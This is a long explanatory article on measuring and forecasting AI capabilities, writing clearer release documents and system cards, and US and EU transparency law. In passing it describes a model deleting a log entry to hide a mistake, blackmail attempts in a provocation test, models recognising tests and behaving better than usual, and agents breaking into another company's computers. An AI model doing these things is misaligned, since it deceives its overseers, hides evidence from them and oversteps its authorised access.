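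In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which changed its estimates again. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. According to Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), METR's figure for GPT-5 was three hours by April. By then, METR had published three different figures for GPT-5's horizon.

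The wide interval for Opus 4.6 was a sign of saturation. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs the model to fail enough tasks, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. It includes much longer tasks and some that need judgement. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates.

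At the worked example's rate of one doubling every seven months, a model would have reached 40 hours in about August 2027. Models reached that length by November 2026, a year after Opus 4.5. At this faster pace, they would reach 167 hours in about seven more months.

Results on the judgement tasks were different. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its own researchers, and the staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models' designs were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". That is real progress, but METR has too few such tasks to establish a trend.

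### Objections to the method

In May 2025, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of its difficulty, though they praised the care METR had taken with its problems. Some evidence supports them. GPT-5 always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others, so something besides length determines which ones it can do. OpenAI also found that the price of a freelance software job, a reasonable stand-in for hours, didn't predict whether models could do it. In METR's note, its author wrote that he still didn't know why.

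Nathan Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026) that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of people. The tasks involve no other agents, rarely penalise mistakes and have answers that a program can check. METR had listed these differences from real work in its original paper, and found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their whole work. METR replies to the criticism of its human timings that the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so errors in individual times hardly affect the slope of the trend. This supports the estimated pace of progress, but the horizon of any one model is still open to doubt.

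*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that decided the results, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon significantly. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests and machine learning jobs, which AI companies train their models to do anyway. METR's author partly agrees, since companies can train models on any task that can be checked automatically.

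The most useful check is how well models do on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete tasks that staff give them. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's curve can turn these rates into a time horizon. If we assume that the tasks in each group are all of medium length, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October. It doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, but recent models on METR's chart have horizons of about a week.

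In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology investor Ramez Naam looks at the 80% horizon, where the gap between real-world results and extrapolations is larger. He puts the real-world horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

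Part of the gap comes from how task length is defined. An expert who knows the project may do a task up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company. OpenAI also warns that staff may give the models different tasks as the models improve, and if they choose harder ones, the success rates will understate progress. Neither explanation accounts for the full gap, which is more than thirtyfold. METR's chart is a good basis for predicting METR's next measurement, but someone forecasting when AI will do a company's research should start from the company's own success rates.

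### Combining many tests into one index

Every benchmark eventually saturates, so researchers also combine them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, merges scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, according to Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, which exam boards developed to compare students who had sat different papers. The basic formula for a model's expected score on a test is:

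expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes how to estimate all three together from the available scores. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable values of C, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

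Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to what METR has measured directly. The rule only connects one set of tests to another, so all the problems with METR's tasks also apply to it.

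A single score can also hide differences in what models are good at. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on the overall index, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering tests alone, as Jaeho Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Someone using the overall index to forecast automated programming would treat the wrong model as the leader.

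#### The companies' own versions

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep an internal version of the index. Anthropic's covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, so its numbers aren't comparable with Epoch's, according to hugobowne's notes on the index, *Epoch AI*. OpenAI's has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

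METR estimates that Anthropic's index has climbed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it is very unsure of that share. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

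Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data on public models alone could reflect a single jump when Mythos arrived and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fitted quite well. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says the report "is missing too much".

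Even so, the report had a large effect. The AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, were among those who revised their forecasts towards faster progress. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but wondered why anyone's view should depend so heavily on the exact points on one graph.

### Traps in a series of scores

A percentage score can't go above 100, so a forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. If it keeps gaining the same number of points each month, it will reach 90% in about 16 months. If it keeps doubling at the same rate, it will reach 90% in about three and a half months and exceed 100% soon afterwards, which is impossible. A logistic curve through the same two scores gives about ten months. It is the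 most sensible of the three, but two points can't confirm it, and it assumes that a perfect score is possible.

Replacing a saturated test takes a lot of work. If METR wanted 50 new 32-hour tasks and timed two people on each, it would need 3,200 hours of skilled labour. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used elsewhere, that would cost $480,000, and METR would need more people whenever someone failed a task.

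Scores from different versions of a benchmark may also not be comparable. Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath raised scores in June 2026, so a chart that joins the old scores to the new ones would show a burst of progress that didn't happen. It's safer to use only scores from the same version, or to retest older models on the new one, as METR did for 14 of its 33 models.

Spending on computation can rise along with scores. OpenAI's o3 scored much lower on FrontierMath after release than in the announcement, for which OpenAI had let it use far more computation. A trend built from companies' best scores may therefore partly measure how much they were willing to spend.

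METR has tried to measure this with the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR tested six models in mid-2026 on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best two achieved gains of only about 1% and 1.5%.

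A series of published scores also leaves out models whose results nobody published. Companies choose which results to announce, and independent testers can't test everything. In the summer of 2026, METR had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. A missing score isn't evidence that a model did badly, but a forecaster who fits a line through the remaining points assumes that the missing ones would have fallen near it.

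### Questions that a published score decides

Forecasting questions need resolution criteria, which specify the source and figure that decide the answer. Polymarket, a prediction market, runs regular bets on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month. In 2025, it settled them by the top score on Chatbot Arena's text leaderboard at a set time, with the site's adjustment for answer style switched off. Ties went to the company whose name came first alphabetically. A trader who knew which model was best could therefore still lose if that model didn't lead the leaderboard under that setting.

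The outcome of a forecasting question can also depend on whether a company's own score counts. For example, a bet that some model would score 20% on FrontierMath by the end of 2024 would have won based on OpenAI's o3 announcement that December, but lost if the rules required an independent test, since Epoch hadn't yet tested o3.

The time horizon has the same weakness. The answer to "Is GPT-5's time horizon above three hours?" would have been no in August 2025 and yes in January 2026, and by April it would have depended on rounding. Good criteria specify the publisher, the version of the test, the date the figure is read, and what happens if the publisher revises the number or retires the test.

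Tests can also disappear before a forecasting question closes. A long-running question on the site Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. One of its conditions is that the AI passes a conversation test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition that no longer takes place.

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they can cover the consequences of a trend. METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, starts from the possibility that AI agents will match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, and collects forecasts of the effects of faster AI research. Such forecasts are more useful to a policymaker than a predicted score, but much harder to check afterwards.

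### How past forecasts did

Early forecasts of benchmark scores were far too low. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned predictions of several scores for June 2022. The forecasters expected the best model to get 12.7% on MATH, the set of competition problems, but it got 50.3%. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, they expected 57.1%, and the best model got 67.5%.

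Forecasters did little better in a larger tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022. The questions covered MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY, and when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction in other subjects, assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, compared with 24.6% for AI experts.

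More recent forecasts have missed in both directions:

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (April 2025), best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by the end of August 2025 | About 75%, and still around 80% in February 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, 80% time horizon | About 4 hours at the end of 2025 | About 4 hours in early 2026 |
| METR (March 2025), 50% time horizon of 167 hours | 2030 | About 40 hours by November 2026; mid-2027 at the current pace |
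| Cotra (January 2026), best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 | About 40 hours by November |

Commenters in tdo's thread who checked *AI 2027* against GPT-5 found it too optimistic about SWE-bench scores, though faulty tasks were probably holding those scores down. According to Naam, its time horizon forecast was only a few months early, but its forecast about real work was wrong by a factor of more than 100.

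Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected time horizons to keep doubling a little less than twice a year, and raised her estimate slightly in case the pace was quickening. Within weeks, Opus 4.6's horizon was measured at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), she called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative but warned that the new measurement was very noisy.

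Her forecast is also hard to score. METR changed its set of tasks two weeks after she made the forecast, and in May it stopped vouching for any measurement above 16 hours on the new set. Her median was 24 hours, above that limit. The November figure comes from another set, where most of the human times are estimates, so we can tell from it that progress was fast but not exactly how far off she was.

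## Writing release documents that are harder to misread

Forecasters and journalists can only work with what a company publishes, so the people who write the announcement and the system card can prevent many misreadings. Most of the necessary steps take little effort, and some have to happen before the model has any scores.

### Fix the tests before the results

A company that chooses its tests after seeing the scores will tend to choose the ones its model did well on. Other sciences deal with this problem through preregistration. Before collecting any data, researchers file a dated plan for what they will measure and how they will analyse it.

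A company can fix its tests in advance even for a model that doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a similar approach to reducing p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers tried out their method on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they filed the final version, with a rule for which future models would count, and later ran it on six models that came out after that date. A company could likewise develop its tests on its current model, fix the list, and then run it on the next one.

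A plan should do more than name the tests. In the template from *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), researchers state how many prompts they tried and on which models, and decide in advance what to do when a model refuses to answer. The refusal rule can change a model's rank, as it did for Claude Fable 5 on several tests. The plan should also name the model snapshot whose results will count, or the company could run the tests on a dozen versions and publish the best result. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a similar protocol for AI evaluations in general.

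For tests of dangerous abilities, the company should also decide in advance which result would change its conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives sample wording in which a company registers its threshold with an outside body. A score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skills, because people with only an undergraduate science background score 60%. A higher score would be minor evidence that the model has these skills and would call for more testing.

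*Reproducibility* (2025) cites a study in which researchers found that preregistration caused more stress and made projects longer, but still recommended it. The delay will matter more to a company with a launch date than to a university. If the company finds a better test halfway through, it can add the test with a date and mark it as a late addition.

### Run the rivals and print the conditions

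The company then has to test its rivals' models on the same tasks, with the same harness, effort and number of attempts. Matching the harness isn't always fair, because a model can do much better in the harness its developer trained it with. The best table therefore shows both the company's own result for the rival's model and the rival's published score. A company that can't run a rival's model should cite the source of the score and say which settings differed.

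The row below is typical of an announcement. The models, the test and all the figures are invented.

| Test | Larch 3 | Larch 2 | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTest | **78%** | 70% | 69% |

This is the same invented row after the company has rerun the rival and added the conditions:

| Test | Larch 3 | Larch 2 | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTest 2.1: 200 tasks, one attempt each, highest effort, our harness, run by us | 78% ± 5.7, $2.10 a task | 70% ± 6.4, $1.30 a task | 74% ± 6.1, $1.60 a task (its developer reports 69% at medium effort) |

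In the original row, Larch 3 leads the rival by nine points. That is slightly more than chance would usually produce on 200 tasks, so a careful reader would probably accept the lead as real. But more than half of it came from running the rival at a lower effort setting. In the new row, the lead is four points, or eight tasks, which could easily be luck. The new row also shows that Larch 3 costs about 30% more per task than the rival.

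A company that has run both models can also print the interval for the difference. If Larch 3 alone solved 24 of the tasks and the rival alone solved 16, that interval is about ±6.2 points, so the lead is still uncertain. The company should explain what its intervals cover, such as how much the score would vary on other tasks of the same kind. According to *New Report*, an announcement from NIST, the US standards agency, common ways of reporting benchmarks can mix up different notions of performance and misstate the uncertainty.

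"Run by us" marks the scores as first-party. Outside groups run some tests in cooperation with the developer, as METR did for Claude Opus 5.5. The database behind Evaluation Cards has a third label, "collaborative", that would fit these tests.

The table should keep every test on the original list, including those where the new model did worse than the old one. If the company has dropped a test since its last release, it should name the test and explain why. Developers seldom volunteer weaknesses. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found a limitations section in only 17.4% of 32,111 model cards. The share was 39% among the 100 most downloaded models, but nearly nine in ten of those sections included disclaimers (such as a warning that the model isn't meant for commercial products), and customers can't learn from a general disclaimer what got worse.

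### Put the conditions next to the anecdote

Safety findings need the same treatment. This is an invented example of the kind of sentence that gets into headlines:

> Larch 3 deleted an entry in its activity log to hide a mistake from its supervisor.

This is a fuller version, also invented:

> In a test we built to tempt it, an early version of Larch 3 deleted a log entry to hide a mistake in 9 of 300 runs. We had asked it to repair a database and planted a fault that destroyed some records. It could report the loss, ignore it or delete the log entry. We told it that the deadline mattered but didn't mention the log, and it worked without human help. The release version did the same in 6 of 300 runs and Larch 2 in 2 of 300, a difference that may be due to chance. We searched 40,000 sessions by our staff and found no similar case.

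The longer version includes the instructions, the model's options, the help it had, the model version, the rate of the behaviour and the evidence from ordinary use. Its first sentence matters most because people will copy it and leave out the rest, so that sentence says that the company designed the test to provoke the behaviour and that the behaviour occurred 3% of the time.

The comparison with Larch 2 helps readers tell whether the behavior is new and whether it has become more common. The number of staff sessions helps them judge how rare it is. If a careful search of 40,000 sessions finds nothing, the true rate is probably below about one in 13,000, whereas "we have not seen this in practice" could mean that someone checked only fifty sessions.

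### Keep a dated log

Companies should log each correction to a release document with its date, the old figure, the new one and the reason, and keep the old versions online. The log at the front of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 is a good start. Announcements need a log too, since far more people read them than read system cards.

The log should also cover changes to the model and the tests. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) recommend version numbers for the metrics, the grading model, the model's settings and the test procedure, since changing any of them can change a score. Without such a record, a reader who sees two different scores for one model can't tell whether the model changed or the test did.

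### Three formats

Several groups have designed standard formats for this information. Three of them show how different the results can be:

| | Evaluation Cards | STREAM | ImpactBench's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Published benchmark results for thousands of models | Chemical and biological benchmark tests in one company's report | How chatbots treat the people who use them |
| Who supplies the content | Software, from public sources | The company | The researchers, from their own tests |
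| What the reader gets | Warnings and lists of missing information | A mark for each criterion | Letter grades |
| Main audience | Researchers, policymakers | Expert reviewers | The general public |

#### Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards is the website behind the audit that found test settings missing from 96.5% of published results. Reuel and colleagues designed it after reviewing 52 papers and interviewing people who use test results. It attaches four signals to the scores:

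- Reproducibility flags a result if the record lacks the settings someone would need to run the test again.
- Reporting completeness is the share of 28 descriptive fields that someone has filled in for the benchmark.
- Provenance covers who reported the score, whether anyone else has, and the known risks of the benchmark.
- Comparability flags scores for the same model and test that differ by more than 5% of the scale, and lists the settings that differ.

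These signals are crude. Completeness measures whether the fields are filled in, not whether the benchmark is good, and comparability doesn't account for chance.

The site has two views of the same data. The default is a summary for regulators and other non-specialists, and researchers can switch to a more detailed one. If nobody recorded the prompting settings, the research view lists the missing fields, while the summary has a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The summary also has short notes on what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. The site deliberately gives no grades or pass marks.

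They also chose to collect the data automatically, because evaluators have rarely kept up with forms they had to fill in by hand. The model cards on Hugging Face support that choice. Liang and colleagues found that only 639 of them had a section on environmental impact, and that automatic model-building tools had apparently generated 542 of those sections.

#### STREAM

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The six groups of criteria cover the threat, how the test works, how the testers elicited the model's best performance, the results, the comparison with human performance and the interpretation. A report can earn a full point, half a point or no points on each criterion.

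McCaslin and colleagues give a company credit only for information in its own report, because they want reviewers to have the evidence in one place. Human experts' scores that appear only in the paper behind a benchmark don't count. The criteria include the exact version of the model, but not a log of later corrections.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports entirely failed the same seven criteria. None included an example question, a full account of how the testers had prompted the model, or a statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. The researchers all helped write STREAM, so they weren't neutral judges of whether its criteria matter, but they sent their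 assessments to the companies for comment.

They also found a case where missing detail could have misled readers about risk. OpenAI tested o3 and its older model o1 on a set of virology laboratory problems, and both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. In OpenAI's version, the model picks one right answer. The test's makers later published a harder version, which they recommend, where the model has to pick all the right answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the scores.

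#### ImpactBench's label

The ImpactBench label looks like a food nutrition panel. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, and an AI judge marked whether each model did something helpful, such as encouraging a student to think, or avoided something harmful, such as flattery. The label shows the results as grades for items such as "Avoids Sycophancy" and "Promotes Agency", plus one overall grade.

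GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B− overall (0.71) and Claude Sonnet 5 gets a C+ (0.69). The grades make a gap of 0.02 look like the difference between a good model and a mediocre one. The gap also depends on the researchers' choice to count every conversation equally, which gives more weight to benchmarks with more conversations. If each benchmark counts equally instead, Luna leads on helpful behaviour by 72.3% to 71.5%, and Sonnet 5 leads on avoiding harm by 59.3% to 58.5%.

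The scenarios are also designed to pressure the models, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that the failure rates aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use. A parent who sees an F for "Promotes Learning & Skill Development" could easily miss that. The label's best feature is that users can click through to the individual tests and conversations, but a screenshot of the grades doesn't include those links.

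### The guide for journalists

The EvalEval Coalition, whose members created Evaluation Cards, has written guides for different readers. Its *Evaluation Cards for Journalists* describes a three-minute check for a claim that a model leads on some test. The reporter finds the model's page, then checks whether anyone besides the developer has reported the score, how complete the record is, whether the compared scores used the same setup, and whether anyone tested the area the claim is about.

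The guide also says that reporters can write that a model has the highest self-reported score on a named benchmark, and that the database has no independent results, instead of calling the model the best. A blank in the database means that nobody reported a result, not that the model scored zero. Reporters should also give the date of the version they used. The site keeps dated snapshots and doesn't edit them, so readers can still check a story from June against June's figures.

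The advice is sound, but the database is incomplete. For example, it lacks Epoch AI's FrontierMath result for GPT-5, so a reporter who followed the guide's suggestion to add "self-reported, not independently verified" to OpenAI's score would be wrong. The longer wording would be correct because it refers only to what is in the database. A safety test missing from the database may also appear in the system card, so a reporter should check there before following the guide's suggestion that a missing test "is your story".

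### Whether better documents change what readers do

Liang and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on how model cards affect downloads. In November 2022, they chose 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model, averaging about 600 words and taking 40 minutes. They then compared the change in weekly downloads, from the three weeks before to the three weeks after, with the change for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

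Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison group didn't change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise in their comparison group. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, but that explanation is weak because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and affected the comparison models too.

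Even the 29% figure doesn't measure understanding. People might download a model because a fuller card made it easier to find or look more professional, without reading about its limitations. The experiment does show that a useful card for a small model takes less than an hour to write.

Studies of labels mostly report people's opinions of them. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 volunteers about a label modelled on the EU's energy ratings. Most of them worked with AI, and none was a complete novice. They liked the label's simplicity, but some misunderstood it or found it technical. Their trust depended largely on who stood behind the label, and they disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves. In *A Solution toward Transparent and Practical AI Regulation* (2024), users also rated a privacy label for AI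 apps favourably, but their ratings don't show whether they would choose a different app because of it.

A larger experiment gives a reason for caution. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw no banner, some saw one that only identified the chatbot as an AI, and others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Some of these warnings also included a statement that this could harm relationships.

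The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective, but they didn't reliably make people less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship. The confidence intervals still allow for a small drop, of about a fifth of a standard deviation, in how right people felt.

A caveat beside a benchmark score might fail as warnings about flattery did, with readers trusting the score less and still choosing the top-scoring model. But Ibrahim and colleagues note that fact-checkers' labels have reduced belief in false claims, and a misleading score is closer to a false claim than to flattery, because it doesn't concern readers' views of themselves.

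Nobody seems to have tested whether readers understand a release table better when it includes intervals and conditions, or whether giving the rate alongside a safety anecdote leads to more accurate news stories. Reuel and colleagues quote an interviewee who said "it's huge" how much time Evaluation Cards saves, but they have not yet done systematic usability testing. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues explain the design of their label but don't report testing it on the public. In a simple first experiment, researchers could show some people the short PatchTest row and others the long one, then ask everyone which model they would buy and how sure they are.

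### Length, standard forms and secrecy

The recommendations above make documents longer, and few people finish the current ones. McCaslin and colleagues found that a company can meet many of STREAM's criteria in a few sentences, and they provide a three-page template. But a card that covers dozens of tests would still grow, partly because STREAM gives no credit for linked documents. The sensible compromise is to put the conditions that change a score's meaning in the table and the rest in the card. Evaluation Cards and ImpactBench both have a short view that leads to a detailed one.

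Standard forms make companies easier to compare, but a company can fill in every box without telling readers much. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this in their reporting standard, STREAM, by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether someone independently checked the answer key. A report could still meet all 28 criteria while describing a bad test, and they warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. The standard also leaves out red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Many of the most alarming anecdotes come from such open-ended testing, so a card also needs room for ordinary prose.

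Security limits what companies can publish about tests that involve weapons. Under STREAM, a company can black out the dangerous parts of an example question, or give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, that confirms them publicly. Keeping most questions private makes a test harder to game, but Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example carries little risk of contamination. Companies could file their test plans with an outside body and publish them at launch, so that rivals don't see them early.

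A fuller anecdote about a safety test can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recognise the test and behave better than usual, much as Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench. A company that describes a scenario in full should keep similar unpublished ones for testing its next model. It should also say when it has replaced a scenario, because a lower rate of bad behaviour on a new test isn't evidence that the model has improved.

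## What the law requires and what outside assessors can check

STREAM and Evaluation Cards are voluntary, but the EU and California now require some of what goes into a system card. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

### What California makes companies publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before releasing one, a developer of any size must publish a transparency report with details such as the model's intended uses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, as the law firm Steptoe explains. Developers can put all of this in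 a system card.

These large developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and comply with it, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. Readers can find out when a company changes a threshold, but the law doesn't prevent the change.

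The law covers extreme risks. Goodwin (2025), another law firm, gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or evades its developer's control. A transparency report can meet these requirements without disclosing how often the model makes things up, flatters users or mishandles a conversation about suicide.

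Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report on these incidents, but Fisher Phillips notes that it will be anonymised, so the public may not learn which company each incident involved.

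A model that deceives its developer can count as a critical safety incident, but not if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. Claude Opus 4's blackmail attempts happened in such a test, so they would not have counted. The exclusion is sensible, but it leaves companies to decide whether to disclose such tests.

A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data for generative AI of any size. According to the digest on CalMatters' page for SB 53, since January 2026 developers have had to post documentation about their training data whenever they release or substantially modify a system. The documentation includes the sources of the data, whether any of it is copyrighted, and when the company collected it. The collection dates give a small clue about contamination, but the law doesn't require companies to measure how much their training data overlaps with test questions.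 xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would expose trade secrets, and a judge refused to suspend it while the case continues.

### Models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). The figure includes the later stages of training, according to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), though a reply points out that Anthropic's largest models could still be above 10²⁶.

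If so, SB 53 probably doesn't require a transparency report for most of this year's Claude models, and Anthropic published their system cards voluntarily. Another company could train an equally capable model below the threshold and publish nothing.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers during a cybersecurity test, and McCandlish said the threshold had also kept this serious incident outside regulation. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It expects this to cover more of its own models than of most rivals', because it thinks it trains more efficiently. A company has little reason to invent a claim that would put it under more regulation.

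### The EU, New York and Illinois

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them.

Most large developers comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each systemic-risk model by the time they release it, or up to 15 business days later if they send an interim version. The report covers the risk assessments and the company's reasons for going ahead. Signatories publish a shortened version only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

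New York's RAISE Act follows California's model. From January 2027, it will require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, that takes effect on the same date. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028.

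| Law | What the public gets | What only officials get |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework; transparency report for each frontier model | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports |
| California AB 2013 | Summary of training data | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety framework | Incident reports |
| EU AI Act and code | Summary of training data; sometimes a short version of the risk documents | Full risk reports; technical documentation on request; serious incident reports |

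In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect California's choices in applying SB 53 to matter well beyond the state.

### Benchmark tables

None of these laws sets rules for the table of scores in a release announcement. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. The ban wouldn't have covered xAI's chart with the missing o3-mini score, or the ranking that Meta earned with a version of Llama 4 that wasn't available to download. The EU requires developers of systemic-risk models to document their evaluation results and methods, but this documentation is for regulators.

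US authorities have used older consumer protection laws to challenge companies' claims about AI accuracy. In 2024, the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patient records and had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Under the settlement, Pieces must explain what any such figure means and how the company calculated it. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, although tests on general text found it was 53% accurate.

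A regulator could use the same laws against a misleading launch table, but none appears to have tried. Such a case would be harder to prove because AI companies mostly publish genuine scores and disclose at least some of the test conditions in a footnote, whereas Pieces and Workado claimed accuracy that regulators said their products didn't have.

The laws are stronger against late system cards. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its transparency report by the time it releases a model. The law exempts sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company might cite this exemption for an "experimental" release like Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the exemption would be hard to apply to a model that anyone can use for free.

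### Enforcement so far

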